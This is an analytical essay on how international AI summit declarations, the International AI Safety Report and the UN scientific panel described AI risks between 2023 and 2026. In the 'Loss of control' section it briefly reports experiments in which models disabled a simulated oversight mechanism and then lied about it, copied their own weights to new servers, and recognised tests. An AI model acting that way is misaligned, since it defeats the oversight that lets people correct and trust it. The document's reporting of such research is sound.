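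Like these proposals, the companies' promises in Seoul included stopping at a dangerous point, but they did not include outside enforcement. The scientists wanted developers to convince a regulator. In Seoul, each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether it had stayed below them. The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, but they did not commit to a minimum amount.

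None of the government texts of 2024 adopted the scientists' phrase "existential risks". The scientists had an easier task, because anyone who found the wording too strong could decline to sign. In the General Assembly, governments needed wording that no member state would block, including those that had come to discuss development. Differences between China and the West cannot fully explain the omission, because scientists from both had agreed on the phrase. Nor can opposition from China explain the wording in Seoul, where ministers from 27 other countries went no further than "severe".

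## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK Government. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100. Governments do not approve the reports' text, so it shows how experts describe their disagreements when diplomats cannot change the wording.

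### Who has the final word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an advisory panel. The UN and the EU also had members from the start, and the OECD joined for the 2025 edition. The panel meets at least twice per edition to comment on drafts. A secretariat, hosted mainly by Britain's AI Safety Institute, collects the comments and coordinates the edits.

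If panel members cannot agree, Bengio decides. Members who still object to the near-final draft can have a differing view printed in a footnote or appendix, but they cannot hold up publication. The IPCC's early rules also allowed objections to be put on record.

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement", and to make no policy recommendations. Explaining why experts disagree is the hardest of these tasks and probably the most useful. For example, a minister who learns that experts disagree because they expect AI to progress at different rates can watch how fast it improves.

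In the interim edition, one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2025 edition added a sentence near the front saying that, in most applications, AI "helps individuals and organisations be more effective". That may be a response to Seoighe, though no document confirms it. Neither full edition lists an appendix of differing views in its contents. Panel members may have had no serious objections or may have settled for comments on the drafts.

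Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. These companies know their models better than anyone else, but they were commenting on evidence about their own products.

Bengio's own views could also bias the report, since he controls its wording and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. But he chose advisers who disagree with one another. Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical, advised on all three editions, and Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried, advised on the last two.

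### Loss of control

Each edition has a short passage on how likely experts think it is that people will lose control of AI.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They lack the capabilities but show early signs of some |
| First view | Implausible | Implausible | Implausible |
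| Second view | Likely | Likely | Likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
| Third view | Low likelihood, but severe enough to consider | Modest likelihood, but severe enough to warrant attention | None |
| Period | Not stated | The next several years | Not stated |

Between 2024 and 2025, the report's wording for the likelihood of an AI system escaping control changed from "low" to "modest". The 2025 summary mentions some progress towards the capabilities a system would need to do this, but no survey showing that experts had raised their estimates. The writers also added a time limit, which should have lowered the likelihood. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a range of probabilities, but the report gives no range for "low" or "modest", so readers cannot tell whether the writers meant to report a change of opinion.

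The 2026 wording loses more information. Bengio and colleagues merged the experts who think loss of control is likely with those who think it is improbable but serious. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both consider it likely enough to merit attention, so a reader would not learn that some experts expect loss of control to happen. This is a mild distortion, and as far as the public record shows, no government asked for it.

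The statement about "early signs" reflects new evidence. In 2024 the case for worrying relied heavily on mathematical models of idealised AI agents. Many of these agents would resist interference with their goals, but most of the models assumed that the goals were random, whereas developers try to choose them. By 2026 researchers had tested real AI models. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning that referred to possibly being in a test. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

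These were simple demonstrations in artificial settings. Models could not yet reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and nobody had shown a model combining all the necessary abilities over a long period. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system to have the capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The ministers in Seoul had treated the first two of these conditions as alternatives.

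The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024 Bengio and his team pointed out that irreversibly losing control of some AI systems need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread for decades without destroying the internet. The 2026 passage focuses on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An expert could therefore call loss of control likely under the 2024 definition and implausible under the 2026 one without contradiction.

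The 2024 edition of the International AI Safety Report traces different views of AI's future risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and whether those measures will work. The 2026 edition points to disagreements about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### The pace of progress

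In 2024, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The interim edition attributes this split to a disagreement about scaling, which means training AI with more computing power and data. Some researchers expected scaling, perhaps combined with moderate new ideas, to produce AI that matched people at most mental tasks. Others thought that deep learning, the dominant method, lacked essentials such as causal reasoning and common sense, and that only unpredictable breakthroughs would supply them.

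The 2025 edition repeats that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model before the report was published. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". Unlike the repeated phrase, the note shows which experts had been wrong and in which direction.

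Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to keep up with the speed of change. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November.

The 2026 edition includes four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030. AI progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but do not say how likely each one is. Such a wide range is hard to prove wrong.

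The International AI Safety Report also included some numerical forecasts, which are more informative because a reader can see who disagrees and by how much. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters.

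Numerical forecasts can also be wrong. Experts thought there was a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts that October. Because the forecast was numerical, policymakers could learn that the experts had been too cautious about mathematics, which they could not have learned from the phrase "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly".

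### Biological weapons

The passages on biology changed most, mainly because of new evidence. In 2024 Bengio and his team concluded that AI presented no "clear current threat" in this area. The few available studies did not clearly show that people could obtain dangerous pathogens more easily with AI than with an internet search. The interim edition did not assess chemical weapons because there was too little research.

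By January 2025 an AI system had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report added that real attempts would still require substantial expertise and resources.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that o3 had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The evidence on real-world help was mixed. An Anthropic study found that AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks resembling steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and had tested older models. Some experts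 still thought that the need for equipment, restricted materials and difficult laboratory work would stop most novices.

The evidence had changed, and so had the burden of proof. In 2024, the lack of evidence that AI helped was a reason to report no clear threat. By 2026, companies were treating the lack of evidence that it did not help as a reason for precautions. Both approaches can be sensible, but they lead to different conclusions from the same uncertainty.

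The 2026 edition also explains why the uncertainty persists. Testing directly whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or the treaties banning such weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This explanation is more useful than another sentence about "some experts", because governments can learn from it what information is missing and why it is hard to get.

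### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 edition introduced the phrase "evidence dilemma" for a problem policymakers face. Measures they take before there is much evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may mean acting too late.

Part of this is the factual claim that AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects, and the reports support it. The o3 results appeared before the 2025 edition was published, and new models quickly made the studies on biological weapons obsolete.

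What governments should do about it is a separate question. Suppose that preventive measures cost C and a disaster would cost L. Suppose also that the measures would prevent the disaster, but only if governments adopted them early. Acting early costs C for certain, while waiting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the disaster. Acting early is cheaper when

p > C / L.

If the measures cost 3 and the disaster 100, governments should act when the probability is above 3%. Six of the ten invented experts gave estimates above 3%. If the measures cost 25, the threshold rises to 25%, and only two gave estimates above it. The evidence dilemma does not include values for p, C or L, so it does not in itself favour early action.

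The wording can still favour one side. The 2025 report warned that acting early might be "unnecessary" but that waiting could "make mitigation impossible". Most people would rather waste some effort than be helpless, so this comparison favours acting early. The report also described waiting for evidence of "impending risk", although many sceptics doubt that any risk is impending. The 2026 report is more balanced, saying that acting early could be "harmful" and that waiting could leave societies "vulnerable". It cites no evidence for this change.

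Elsewhere the reports went beyond describing the choice. The interim edition concludes that the precautionary principle implies an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The principle holds, roughly, that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare" for it, and called planning for several scenarios "essential". Many sceptics could accept these modest recommendations, but the project's rules forbid recommendations, and how much to spend on an uncertain danger is a political judgement.

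Governments could also decide in advance which test results would trigger which measures. The 2025 edition acknowledges that such plans may reduce the dilemma. But they depend on reliable tests, and by 2026 models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

### Scope and balance

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that the project had "accomplished a great deal in a short time". But the choice of subjects is open to criticism, especially in the 2026 edition. The number of sections on specific risks fell from thirteen in 2025 to eight in 2026. Bengio's team dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. Several of the dropped subjects are present harms, which critics of the Bletchley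 summit had already called neglected.

In defence, Bengio argues that the most uncertain risks benefit most from careful analysis, and that the UN's scientific panel can cover AI's broader effects. The UN launched the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. Besides extreme risks, the 2026 edition still covers fraud, sexual imagery made without consent, unreliable medical advice, lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots.

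The defence is weaker where Bengio and colleagues explain their focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on risks at the "frontier", because experts had helped persuade governments to concentrate on those risks. A government that later cites the report's focus as independent evidence of what matters most would partly be relying on its own earlier position.

Another objection is that balanced phrases hide how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or nine-tenths. The interim edition partly answers this by stating that expert opinion "cannot replace" research into the risk itself. Surveys of AI experts are also unreliable, so printing a percentage could make a poor measurement look like a scientific finding.

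That is a good reason to explain the surveys' weaknesses, but not to leave out their results. The report printed forecasts of AI progress from small groups and named who had made them. It could have done the same for loss of control by using the 2023 survey of AI authors, which had asked about disasters caused by an inability to control AI. Readers would have learned more from even a flawed figure than from the word "some".

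Some press coverage was less careful than the report itself. heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing safety practices were insufficient, whereas the report had found that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Computer Weekly was more accurate, reporting that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

### Which governments took part

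Governments take part in the project by nominating panel members, who can be officials or academics. The 2026 panel gave "technical feedback only", and every edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the supporting governments. Members still have a duty to promote the findings at home, according to the British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), for example, introduces the findings to Australians and names the country's representative.

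Thirty countries nominated members for the interim and 2025 editions, including China, which chose Yi Zeng, and the United States, which chose Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The October 2025 update still gave the number as 30. The list of contributors in the 2026 edition omits the United States without explanation, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) put the number of countries at 29 in a summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report still drew on American expertise, because American academics helped write it and American companies reviewed it. But the American government's absence left the country where most of the leading AI companies are based with no official duty to promote the findings.

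The 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN as well as 29 countries. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, describes the report as "backed by" this panel, which overstates the panel's role of providing "technical feedback". CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that countries and organisations nominated all of the more than 100 experts, but they nominated about a third.

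The report's influence on summit texts is hard to establish. Ministers in Seoul had the interim edition, which covers both dangers they named. They left out its account of the disagreement about loss of control and its finding of no strong evidence that current AI helped people make biological weapons. The British discussion paper of 2023 had also covered both dangers, so the ministers may not have taken them from the report.

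Ministers from the host countries also wrote forewords. Before the Paris summit, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading, and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A year later, before the summit in India, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw titled his foreword "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He wrote that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, though that edition no longer had a section on the global divide in AI.

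## Risk language from Paris to New Delhi, 2025 to 2026

Warnings about AI largely disappeared from summit declarations in 2025 and 2026, although scientists kept issuing them. Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments had asked for the report at Bletchley, and ministers in Seoul had looked forward to reading it before the Paris summit. The ministers had also hoped to have proposals ready by then for thresholds at which AI's risks would become severe. The Paris statement mentions neither the report nor any threshold.

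### What Paris kept of Bletchley

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full Paris statement with a list of its signatories. The governments that signed it used the word "risk" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They did not mention misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology or catastrophic harm.

Most of what remained of Bletchley in these texts was praise for it. Governments called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted companies' voluntary commitments. They also wrote that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". These passages show that governments had worked on safety, but they don't name the risks that had worried them.

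The Paris wording on false information was more accurate than Bletchley's. Governments at Bletchley had noted only a "potential for unforeseen risks" from deceptive content, while in Paris they treated the risks to information as real and already under discussion.

Most of the Paris statement is about access to AI, open models, jobs, energy and avoiding "market concentration". Critics of Bletchley had wanted more attention to the harms AI was already causing. The agenda in Paris was broader, but governments named fewer of those harms than they had at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration lists "bias mitigation" and "privacy" among the issues to address. Neither term appears in the Paris statement, though it does refer to human rights, gender equality and consumer protection.

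### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

US vice-president JD Vance spoke in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump took office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He told the other leaders that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

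The United States declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign, Law Gazette reported, so the speech is only indirect evidence of them. Signing would not have regulated anything, so a dislike of regulation can hardly be the full explanation. The statement committed its signatories to starting the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. That commitment is a plausible reason for the refusal, since the Trump administration later rejected global governance of AI altogether.

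A spokesman for the prime minister told reporters that Britain had not signed the statement because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* also quotes him denying that the decision was about the United States. In March the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard" on the wording but had been unable to agree to all of it (Clark, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. She did not say which sentences Britain had wanted to change, so it is unclear whether British negotiators had tried to restore any of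 the Bletchley warnings.

The two governments seem to have refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more substance on governance and security, while the United States used its speech to attack excessive caution. Later accounts blurred the difference. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, Anda Bologa writes that both countries refused because the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security.

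Vance's speech came too late to explain the weak wording. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on 7 February, four days before he spoke, EU governments received a text "to be adopted". American diplomats may still have asked for changes earlier.

### Red lines

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025. At the Kananaskis summit that June, the leaders issued several short statements instead of a communiqué. The statement on AI was about prosperity, and dealt mainly with helping small companies and public services use the technology and with supplying the energy it needs. Less than two years earlier, in the Hiroshima code of conduct, the same seven countries had told developers to watch for models that copy themselves.

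In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures, including Bengio and Hinton, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross in building or using AI, and on ways to enforce them. The extinction statement of 2023 had set no deadline and had asked governments only to treat the danger as a priority, which a government can claim to be doing at any time.

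The Security Council debated AI again that same week, with South Korea presiding and Bengio among the briefers. The debate focused mainly on war and international security. Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and repeated his demand for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In the Council's first AI debate, in 2023, the American delegate had concentrated on harms such as disinformation and bias. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

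Governments did not take up the call at the next AI summit, in New Delhi five months later. The declaration they endorsed there doesn't mention red lines or rule out any use of AI. The deadline was tight but not absurd, since governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol after only nine months of formal talks. But the United States had led the push for that treaty, whereas in New Delhi Kratsios said again that his government "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Without the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, an agreement on red lines would have left out much of what it was meant to limit.

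### The New Delhi declaration

India held its AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, explain that the hosts wanted to move the discussion from building the most capable models to getting useful AI to people poorly served by earlier technology. The researchers work at Carnegie India, a partner of one of the summit's working groups, so they know the hosts' aims well but are not detached judges of the result.

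India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has a short passage on each of seven themes, including skills, science, energy and access to AI. In it, governments credit AI with "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". They come closest to a warning when they say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but they don't explain what those aspects are. CEPA shortens the phrase to "potential security aspects remain important", which makes governments sound more worried than they were, because they had only called it important to understand those aspects better.

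Brookings notes that Bengio was in New Delhi to present the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The declaration does not mention the report or its findings on loss of control and biological weapons.

Some of the vocabulary changed between the preparations and the final text. One of the summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding passage of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues write that this group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration refers to a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. These are probably the same project, and if so, someone deliberately removed "safe" and "safety".

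The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before governments met to adopt the declaration. The words "risk" and "safety" were already absent from this draft, before the last round of negotiation, and the final version differs only in spelling, grammar and similar details. The draft has "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries' names. Because it was already a revision, it cannot show whether India's first version contained a warning that other governments removed.

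The companies' promises also changed. In Seoul they had promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. In New Delhi thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. Both New Delhi promises are useful, and a test in Hindi may well reveal dangers that a test in English misses, but a company could keep both and still release a model it considered dangerous.

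Most of the New Delhi declaration did not need to discuss extinction, because its subject was spreading the benefits of AI. The same was true of the Chinese resolution of 2024 on helping developing countries. But in the passage on secure and trusted AI, governments did address the dangers, and they wrote of "potential security aspects" when criminals had already been using AI for fraud for years. A minister who read only this passage would think that experts had found little to worry about, so the omission is a distortion. It affects present harms as much as future ones. The declaration does not mention bias, privacy or human rights, and the only burden it attributes directly to AI is the growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

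### Counting the words

CEPA reported that the New Delhi declaration never uses "risk" or "safety", and the official text confirms this. The table compares it with the three earlier declarations by uses per thousand words, with raw counts in brackets. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, uses "risk" 18 times in 1,135 words, or 15.9 times per thousand. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude the lists of countries at the end. The Bletchley text comes from the UK government, and the Seoul leaders' text comes from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

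| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| "Risk" | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Control" | 1.8 (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Development" | 4.4 (5) | 10.3 (7) | 10.1 (8) | 12.3 (11) |

In a similar count, Singh and colleagues found 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to AI safety. Their numbers are higher, apparently because they included the word "safe".

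The word "risk" becomes less frequent from each summit to the next, but how steady the decline looks depends on which Seoul text is counted. The statement from the ministers, who met there a day after the leaders, uses "risk" 22 times, more than the Bletchley text, and describes the dangers in more detail. Because it is also longer, its rate is about 13 per thousand words, somewhat below Bletchley's. If the table used the ministers' statement instead of the leaders', most of the decline would come in Paris.

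The frequency of the word "safety" is a poor measure of how much governments warned. The Seoul leaders used it slightly more often per thousand words than governments had at Bletchley, yet they described no specific danger. Several of those uses were in names, such as the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The word was also becoming less popular. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test AI for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government can therefore drop the word and continue the work, and some of the fall in the table reflects new names.

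The figures for "development" are the most misleading guide to how much governments wrote about the needs of poorer countries, because the word has several meanings. At Bletchley, four of its five uses concerned economic or sustainable development. In New Delhi, only one of the eleven clearly did, in the phrase "economic and social development". The others are about things like "workforce development", "research and development" and the development of AI itself. The subject did change, but other words show it better. "Access" appears seven times in the New Delhi declaration and never in the Bletchley one. "Voluntary" appears ten times in New Delhi, about once every 90 words.

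A count also doesn't measure importance. "Catastrophic" appears only once in the Bletchley Declaration, but it did more to set the tone than all five mentions of development. The Seoul leaders use "risk" four times, mostly without saying what might go wrong. Two of those uses are in the term "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation.

### How many governments signed

News reports give different totals for both summits, partly because governments joined late and partly because reporters counted organisations as countries.

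The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60 Paris signatories: 58 countries (counting the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission. Law Gazette counted all 60 as national governments and then added the two organisations again. Climate Action later reported 61 countries and the same two organisations, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. Late signatures would explain the higher numbers, though neither report identifies the extra countries.

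For New Delhi the sequence is clearer:

- On 21 February India announced 88 endorsements. The headline of the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls them 88 countries, but the minister quoted in the article said 86 countries and two organisations.
- A copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, because Bangladesh had joined.
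- On 24 February the total reached 91 with Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 names, the last addition being Colombia.

The correct total is 90 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, which counts the two organisations twice.

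The United States, Britain, China and Russia are all on the list of endorsers, but countries could endorse without being much involved. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

### Does wider agreement require weaker wording?

The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories and the weakest warning, which fits the idea that each additional government makes a text blander. CEPA argues that the breadth was "by design", since the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reports that the text was still unpublished a day after it was due, while the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tried to "maximize the number" of signatories.

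The earlier summits don't fit the idea so well. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, the Seoul leaders' declaration was much vaguer, though only ten countries joined it, all on friendly terms and without China. The next day, 27 countries agreed to the far more explicit ministerial statement. So a larger and more varied group has twice accepted stronger wording than a smaller one.

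Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley, 26, including India, later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it. These countries had all agreed on the Bletchley wording, so it could have served as a starting point in Paris and New Delhi. Some of the 64 countries that first endorsed a declaration after Bletchley might have objected to that wording, but no published draft or statement shows that anyone asked them.

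The hosts' aims explain more of the wording than their wish for many endorsements does. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit and limited it to the most advanced models. France chose "action" as its theme and India chose "impact", and each government wrote a text to match. The New Delhi draft supports this explanation, because its wording was practically final while the list of countries was still blank. The 92 endorsements came afterwards, and India made no further concessions to get them. But India may have kept the draft mild from the start because it expected objections, so its wish for a long list could still have influenced the wording.

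The change of American administration is the most likely source of such objections. The United States joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts under Joe Biden, but Donald Trump's vice-president, who mocked "hand-wringing about safety", would have been very unlikely to endorse either. Brookings suggests that the Trump administration could accept the New Delhi declaration because its commitments were voluntary and non-binding. The declaration also refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and does not name the United Nations, whose dialogue and panel governments had supported in Paris. These differences made it easier for the United States to sign. But American opposition cannot fully explain the missing warnings, because the Paris text also lacked them and the United States did not sign it. Once the United States had refused, the other governments could have restored the Bletchley wording without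 losing an American signature, but they either lacked the time or did not want to.

Commercial competition gave every host a reason to sound confident. CEPA describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power, with France announcing investments of €109 billion and the United States promoting its $500 billion Stargate project. Pledges in New Delhi exceeded $200 billion, a figure Nolan (2026) puts beside the declaration in the headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. American officials also promoted exports of American chips and models there. A government trying to attract a data centre has little interest in declaring that AI may be catastrophic. But Britain was also courting AI companies in 2023 and issued a warning, so competition probably strengthened the hosts' preferences more than it created them.

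The wording of the New Delhi declaration makes it hard to explain why Britain signed. Britain had turned down the Paris statement for being unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has a passage on the security of AI systems, which the Paris statement lacked, but it does not mention national security and leaves governance to voluntary measures. By British ministers' standards from a year earlier, it was at best a slight improvement. Another change was that the United States, which had not signed in Paris, signed in New Delhi.

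## The UN scientific panel on AI and its first report

Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the UN created a scientific panel on AI whose reports governments cannot edit. Member states had promised one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but left its design for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led several months of negotiations over resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, and the panel published its first report on 1 July 2026.

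### The dispute over a link to governments

Developing countries wanted governments to have a formal role in the panel. In March 2025 their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), called for a plenary of government representatives, officers elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. It argued that the panel needed "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility. It did not ask for governments to approve reports line by line, though a plenary might have claimed that power later.

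Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, recalls a smaller demand in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for more say in nominating experts. The bloc may have lowered its demands during the talks, or Oweke may be understating them. He recalls that richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

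Under the first draft resolution, dated 19 March, the secretary-general would have appointed 20 experts and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to work with them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The revision of 15 May gave developing countries much of what they had asked for. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year, given the panel its views and elected half of the committee that chose the scientists. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped the plenary less than three weeks later. Under that text, the secretary-general would recommend 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them.

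Negotiation made the rules on conflicts of interest stricter. The second revision only "encourages" candidates to disclose them. The third revision requires disclosure and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The adopted text extends that limit to "affiliation", so no company or university can have more than two members either. Oweke says that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, which would explain why consensus did not weaken these rules.

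According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments sets the rules of procedure, including how to prepare and approve reports. Resolution 79/325 has no such rules and no process for writing them. It does not specify how panel members should settle an argument over wording, or whether a member who loses the argument can publish an objection.

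The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council of states review the annual report and add footnotes, which would have let governments object in public without changing the scientists' text. The adopted resolution does not include this proposal. Governments can instead give their views in a session with the co-chairs up to twice a year.

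On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated a fourth revision of the draft resolution under a silence procedure and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted the resolution almost six weeks later.

### Forty members

In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026, four days before the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly appointed the 40 he recommended. The vote was 117 to two, according to the UN record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

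The United States had requested the vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, but six months earlier it had let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence of its opinion. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter".

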